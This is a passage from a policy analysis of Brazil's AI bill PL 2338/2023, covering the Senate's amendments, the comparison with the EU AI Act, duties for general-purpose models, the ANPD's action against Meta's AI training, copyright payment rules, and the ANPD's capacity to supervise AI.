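On 28 November 2024 the Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, at the request of the national industry confederation, CNI. The only protection for workers that remains is a duty on the authorities to draw up guidelines with the labour ministry. Removing the provisions weakens the participation that Bioni wants, because trade unions are among the few organisations with members, staff and a direct interest in such assessments. In December Gomes also removed risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the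 criteria for adding new high-risk uses. A new article 77 leaves rules on the circulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including AI moderation, to separate legislation.

Zanatta and Rielli list these changes as setbacks but judge the outcome "very positively" and urge Congress to pass the bill. They are writing for Data Privacy Brasil, and the assessment is theirs, not Bioni's. Their detailed comparison covers only the November and December versions, so it leaves out how the right to an explanation has narrowed since 2023. The compromise looks like a bigger concession when compared with the original bill. But it brought wide support, and Gomes could name the banking federation Febraban, São Paulo's industry federation FIESP and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede among the bill's backers.

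### Did Brazil copy the European Union?

Grossi complains in the FIEMG study that "high risk" and "excessive risk" come from foreign models, particularly the European one, and do not fit the categories of Brazilian liability law. He is right about the origin. Like the bill, the EU's AI Act prohibits some uses, lists others as high-risk and imposes duties on those. Several uses on the two high-risk lists, such as hiring and access to public services, are much the same.

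Mattiuzzo told the senators that she knew of no other country that had created specific rights for people affected by AI, as the bill's rights chapter does. Estela Aranha, then an adviser at the justice ministry and another former member of the commission, argued that Brazil needed them. The EU could leave such rights out of its AI Act because its data protection regulation already provided for human review and other safeguards, but Brazil lacked equivalent protections. She answered Mattiuzzo's complaint about scaling by saying that the rights are general but what they require depends on the effect of the system. Someone whose pay is set by an algorithm must be able to find out how much a job will earn him, while users of a less consequential system would be entitled to less.

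The EU's final AI Act of 2024 includes a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The Senate moved the Brazilian bill closer to the European law when it limited the bill's own right to an explanation in a similar way. Industry critics who want a lighter law and also complain that the bill imitates Europe's are therefore making demands that conflict.

Bioni's own answer to the charge is regulatory interoperability, a term in the subtitle of his 2023 position paper with Garrote and Guedes. Laws are interoperable when they share enough concepts for companies and regulators to work across borders, even though each country sets its own rules. A company that documents a hiring program for the EU could reuse most of that documentation in Brazil, but it would also have to test for discrimination as the Inter-American convention defines it. Bioni told the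 senators that the LGPD had succeeded partly because Congress started from a proposal in line with the international debate.

Rodrigues raised the opposite concern about foreign models. She cited the researcher Tarcízio Silva, who wants AI rules to take account of structural racism and digital colonialism, meaning the dependence of poorer countries on technology that others design and control. On this view, a system that passes European tests may still be unacceptable in Brazil. Brazil's rules can still be interoperable with those of other countries as long as shared standards are a minimum and Brazil remains free to demand more.

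Bioni also worked on these questions internationally in 2024, when Brazil chaired the G20 and he co-chaired a T20 task force. He wrote a piece with Jaqueline Pigatto, Louise Karczeski and Nathan Paschoalini on opportunities in the digital economy and AI at the G20. The T20 and the G20's civil society, labour and women's groups issued the São Luís Declaration, a joint statement on AI addressed to the member states. Such statements are not binding, but they gave organisations from outside the richest countries a way to address the governments that largely shape international rules.

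Europe has meanwhile become a less stable model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026. They would start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Supporters of a lighter law can fairly take this as a sign that the duties are hard to put into practice. But the proposal kept the risk classes, so it supports a longer transition more than a return to PL 21/2020.

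### What each side wants from the Chamber

In December 2024, Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to pass the Senate's text without further setbacks. Zanatta and Rielli feared most that deputies would weaken the rules on high-risk systems and the authorities' power to intervene. By mid-2025 the organisation said the bill could and should still improve, and pointed to the law's scope and to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Guedes had said that the coalition wanted further amendments. Opponents of the worker and copyright provisions had failed to remove them completely in the Senate and could try again.

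Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has described his own preferences only in general terms. In June 2026 he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Gomes had used almost the same phrase in 2023, when he joked that Congress needed a precise, minimalist and living law because the subject could change between two committee meetings. Both camps can accept the phrase because it would mean a short statute whose details regulators fill in for Peck, and a detailed one whose risk classes the authority can update for Bioni.

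Ribeiro was clearer about industrial policy. He wanted priority for a bill on data-centre investment but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026) in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. That keeps the AI bill simpler but separates regulation from investment, although Data Privacy Brasil and Ibrac both wanted Congress to consider the two together.

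Other rules are moving ahead in the meantime. Startupi noted in July that even without an AI law, companies had to meet strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 elections. Senado Notícias lists separate bills on AI governance in the public sector (PL 846/2026) and on using AI to monitor men who have attacked women (PL 750/2026). In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. It provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

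The consumer bill could restore some of what the Senate removed, for example when a company's software closes a customer's account. But job applicants and passers-by scanned by police cameras would still depend on PL 2338/2023, because they are not customers of the employer or the police.

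## Generative AI, training data and the choice of a supervisor

The CV screener in the earlier examples is easy to classify because its supplier sells it for one purpose. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can translate a letter, write software or rank job applicants, and their developers cannot list every use in advance. If a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot functions as a high-risk system, even if its developer never offered it for hiring.

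General-purpose models are hard to classify under PL 2338/2023 because the bill's risk classes depend on context. Bioni and colleagues explain that a regulator has to look at a particular situation, assess the risks to the people in it, and set duties accordingly. When a developer releases a general-purpose model, that situation does not exist yet. The assessment could wait until someone uses the model for a specific purpose, such as hiring, but a recruiter knows almost nothing about the model's training data or test results.

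The position paper treats generative AI, foundation models (large models that others adapt to their own purposes) and large language models as one category. It accepts that the terms differ but says they raise much the same regulatory questions. It rejects as alarmist the idea that existing and proposed laws cannot govern such models, and suggests three changes to make the risk-based approach fit them better.

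### The remedies and the Senate's text

The simplest change is to name general-purpose AI in the law. The 2023 bill did so only in passing. Article 13 required suppliers of such systems to include the intended uses in their preliminary assessment, but the bill did not define the term. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the Senate's text defines it as covering systems based on a model trained on large-scale data that can serve many purposes, including some it was not designed for. The text also defines generative AI and recognises systemic risk, meaning significant harm that such models could do to individual and social rights. The preliminary assessment, now voluntary for most systems, remains compulsory for general-purpose and generative ones.

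Bioni and colleagues also want developers to consider risks they can reasonably expect, as well as those they already know. For example, the developer of a chatbot can expect people to ask it about doses of medicine, even if the terms of use forbid it. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. In the 2023 bill the duty was part of the impact assessment, so it applied only when a model served a high-risk purpose. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act imposed a similar duty on every foundation model.

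The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected that the Parliament's rule would in effect treat all these models as high-risk and make them unviable. Bioni and colleagues reply that the models already pose specific risks, including disinformation, discrimination, weaker competition and environmental damage. They think these risks justify an assessment, though they accept that the law may need to adjust some requirements because of the burden. Their reply is convincing for large developers, which can afford to test their models before release, but weaker for a start-up with a small Portuguese-language model and few users.

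The Senate moved away from this proposal. A draft of its text had required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market. Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes removed this requirement in December 2024, along with other provisions on information integrity. The compulsory preliminary assessment does not fully replace it, because the assessment is meant to determine a system's risk class. The text reserves further duties for models with systemic risk, so the reach of those duties will depend heavily on how the authorities interpret that term.

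Finally, the paper proposes dividing duties more precisely along the supply chain. The 2023 bill recognised only suppliers and operators. The Senate's text distinguishes the developer of a system, the distributor who makes it available and the "applicator" who uses it. Each has duties that match its role, and a company preparing an impact assessment may request information from the others, subject to trade secrecy. For example, a recruitment firm could ask the developer of its chatbot for bias test results.

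The firm might not get them. The European Parliament's version, which the paper describes approvingly, required the original developer, for as long as it provides the service, to cooperate with companies that build on its model. A right to request information is weaker than that duty, especially when a small Brazilian firm has to enforce it against a foreign developer that invokes trade secrecy.

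Bioni and colleagues also report a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others for three layers of audits. Auditors would examine the developer's internal procedures, the model before its release, and each application for as long as it is in use. This suits general-purpose models well, because auditors can do much of the testing before anyone knows all the uses and still examine the hiring tool separately.

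### Outdated at birth, or too expensive for investors?

In May 2023 The Brazilian Report's *For experts, AI regulation bill is born dated* argued that the bill predated the ChatGPT boom and so might be ineffective against the problems of language models. The jurists had indeed nearly finished their work when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the bill regulates uses of AI, and an applicant rejected by a chatbot has the same interest in an explanation as one rejected by an older program. The outdated part of the bill was its picture of a market with one supplier and one operator, which the Senate's definitions largely correct.

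The objection is stronger for harms that do not come from a decision about a particular person. If people use a model to flood a town with fake news, no resident has a decision to contest, and the use may not match any high-risk purpose. The Senate cut back the duty to anticipate foreseeable risks, which would have helped most in such cases.

At the October 2023 hearing, according to Senado Federal's transcript, Juliano Maranhão described a market in which some companies supply computing power, data and expertise, others develop foundation models or adapt them to a field such as law, and the rest build applications. He said that a large foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that defenders of PL 21/2020 feared detailed rules would block such investment. He himself complained that neither bill removed the institutional obstacles to investing in innovation.

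He wanted more flexible public procurement, money from the national science fund for computing and data centres, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. The commission of jurists had discussed such rules but left them out of its draft. The position paper's remedies do not fill this gap, because they assign duties but do not raise capital.

They do bear on the fear of deterring investors. If the original developer carries most of the duties, Brazilian companies that adapt foreign models have less to do and can ask the developer for documentation. A Brazilian company that trains its own model has more duties. Still, when a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the work of documenting it is unlikely to determine whether anyone in Brazil builds one. The Senate's text partly addresses Maranhão's point with guidelines on public investment in AI and priority access for start-ups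 to regulatory sandboxes.

### Meta and the legitimate-interest test

Brazil has already applied an existing law to personal data used in AI training. In June 2024 Meta introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its platforms. Meta relied on legitimate interest and did not ask for consent. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the practice as a preventive measure and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais for non-compliance.

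In his book on consent, Bioni breaks the legitimate-interest test into four steps. The ANPD's own guide, published a few months before the Meta case, merges the last two. Applied to Meta, the test works like this:

1. **Purpose.** The company needs a lawful purpose connected to a concrete situation. Commercial purposes count, so developing an AI product can qualify, but a vague plan to "improve AI" may not be specific enough.
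2. **Necessity.** It may use only the data it strictly needs. Meta would have to explain why it could not achieve the same result with less data, or with licensed or anonymised material.
3. **Balance.** The company's interest must not outweigh people's rights and reasonable expectations. The ANPD observed that people had shared posts to keep in touch with friends and others, sometimes many years earlier, and would not necessarily expect them to end up training an AI system.
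4. **Safeguards.** The company must be open about what it does and reduce the risks, for instance by giving people an easy way to object.

The ANPD gave four reasons for the suspension. It considered legitimate interest an inadequate legal basis, in part because posts and photos can reveal sensitive data, which that basis does not cover. It also found that Meta had not informed people clearly, had made it too hard for them to exercise their rights, and was using children's data without proper safeguards. These findings were preliminary, and the suspension was meant to prevent harm while the case continued.

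On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, and offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. It also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s while the ANPD's inquiry continued.

These conditions mainly improved the safeguards. They also helped with the balance, since a person who has received a clear notice is less likely to be surprised. They did not settle the problem of sensitive data, because a public post about an illness could still be used in training unless its author objected. An objection form also helps only those who read the notice and act on it, which is the weakness Bioni finds in consent. The reasoning in his two books would support a further step, such as publishing Meta's balancing test so that researchers and consumer groups could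 challenge it on everyone's behalf.

In August 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved PL 6706/25, which would amend Brazil's internet law to say that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). The ANPD already assumed this in the Meta case, so the bill would mostly confirm its position.

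### Copyright and payment

The same training data can raise a separate copyright question. A photographer who posts a portrait holds the copyright, while the person pictured has rights over their image and personal data. An objection by one does not determine the other's rights.

The 2023 bill left payment for creators open, but the Senate added rules on it after a campaign by musicians, actors and journalists. Zanatta and Rielli call the resulting section one of civil society's main victories and describe three obligations. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they have used. Rights holders may prohibit the use of their works where that use conflicts with their interests. Companies that use protected works to develop AI must pay the rights holders, but only if those rights holders live in Brazil.

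Rights holders may negotiate collectively, and the payment must take into account the company's size and the effects on competition. Research organisations, museums, libraries and schools are exempt if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the copyright rules because the subject was too complex, but Gomes rejected the amendment.

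Each obligation depends on the summary. A novelist cannot prohibit a use she does not know about, and a collecting society cannot negotiate well without knowing roughly how much of its members' work went into a model. Yet the summary is subject to trade secrecy, so a company might publish only a list of broad categories. Prohibition also has limited effect after training, because it is difficult to remove one book from a finished model. The Senate's text therefore keeps the company liable for damage even if the author objects later.

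On 3 August 2026 Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body, debated these rules. According to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), Sérgio Branco of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro argued that transparency about training data should serve the governance of communication as a whole, as well as rights holders. He also warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. Silvana Bahia, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, said AI was taking over a role in mediating knowledge that had mainly belonged to journalism, education and research.

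Her point explains why newspapers have so much at stake. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot may never visit the site that paid for the reporting. A payment rule could compensate for some of that loss, but large publishers with lawyers would probably gain more from it than local papers, unless the local papers negotiate together. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), the duty to pay was still in the bill on 5 November.

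Bioni and colleagues list copyright among the risks of generative AI but do not propose a payment scheme. At the 2023 hearing, Maranhão addressed the related question of who owns what an AI system produces, and wanted to leave it to the courts.

### One coordinator and many regulators

General-purpose models also strengthen Bioni's case for a coordinating authority that sets minimum standards each sector can raise. The same model may help a bank assess borrowers, a hospital summarise records and an employer rank applicants. Without a coordinator, the central bank and the health agency might each examine it from scratch. A coordinator could give them common requirements to start from, which Bioni told the senators should include basic duties of information. The central bank might then add tests for credit models, and the health agency might require clinical evidence.

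The Senate's version of this is the SIA, which the ANPD would coordinate, working with sector regulators such as the central bank, Anatel for telecommunications and Anvisa for health. The ANPD would also represent Brazil in international AI bodies, make rules on public information and impact assessments, and regulate activities that have no regulator of their own. A permanent council for regulatory cooperation, the CRIA, would produce guidelines, and a committee of scientists and other experts would advise on technical development. Zanatta and Rielli write that the Senate chose this arrangement over a central authority in 2024, and that businesses had wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new agency.

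The ANPD would regulate the employer's screening system, and the central bank would take the lead on the bank's credit program. This arrangement fits Bioni's argument only if the common minimum standard also binds the sector regulators. If the ANPD can only invite them to cooperate, a regulator close to its industry could apply a lower one.

### Is the ANPD ready?

At the 2023 hearing, Bioni argued for a coordinator but did not name the ANPD. The agency's main advantage is experience. It already supervises companies in every sector, and the Meta case showed that it can act against one of the largest within days. It is also preparing for AI without waiting for the bill. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency is setting up an AI centre to build infrastructure and train specialists.

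But the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, and some high-risk AI systems use hardly any. A fault in software that controls a power grid, for example, is an engineering problem, and the ANPD would need the electricity regulator's help with it. That is a good argument for the SIA, but it also shows how much the ANPD would depend on others.

The ANPD's enforcement record is mixed. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reports that 78 percent of its sanction proceedings were unfinished in November, with 28 under analysis, and that essential LGPD rules were still pending. These figures imply only about 36 proceedings in six years, but the ANPD could not impose sanctions until August 2021 and had no rules for calculating fines until 2023. In June 2026 it was considering proceedings against 21 public bodies and companies that had ignored orders to name a data protection officer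 and provide a contact channel, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). If organisations neglect these basic duties, a regulator will have trouble getting them to write serious impact assessments.

Staffing is part of the problem. The ANPD has advertised for outside consultants to write technical reports on AI and child protection, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital* (2026). On 1 December it opened the post of head of security incidents to private-sector candidates at 14,419.69 reais a month, about half what a company would pay an information security manager, according to Queiroz's *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (2026). At that salary, the ANPD will find it hard to keep people who can test a language model.

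The agency's legal position has improved. It began in 2020 as part of the president's office and became a separate public body in 2022, and a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency in September 2025. The A in ANPD now stands for *Agência* instead of *Autoridade*. *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados* (Rodrigues and Carrara, 2026) describes the change as a sign of maturity that expands the agency's capacity to supervise.

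However, the agency's legal form does not guarantee its independence. Its first president, a reserve colonel appointed by Jair Bolsonaro, left in November 2026 after six years, and an acting president now runs the agency. Critics had objected from the start to military officers on the board of a body that protects fundamental rights. Fixed terms protect directors from dismissal, but Brazil's president still nominates them, subject to Senate approval.

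The ANPD has also taken on enforcement of the 2025 digital statute for children and adolescents, in addition to the LGPD (Rodrigues, 2026, *ANPD recebe contribuições para agenda regulatória 2027-2028*). Until Congress passes PL 2338/2023, it can act on AI only through its existing powers. It can stop a company from training on personal data unlawfully, as it did with Meta, but it has no general power to demand an algorithmic impact assessment.

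Bioni told the senators in 2023 that the bill should define more clearly how the future regulator must account for its work, which he said would benefit businesses as well as civil society. The agency's new form helps because Brazil's general law on regulatory agencies requires public consultations, impact analyses and annual reports to Congress. In September 2026, ANPD (2026) invited comments on its regulatory agenda for 2027–2028 and on a plan to evaluate the results of its rules up to 2030. For AI, a useful evaluation would show how many complaints people made, how long the agency took to decide them, and how often a company had to change its system.
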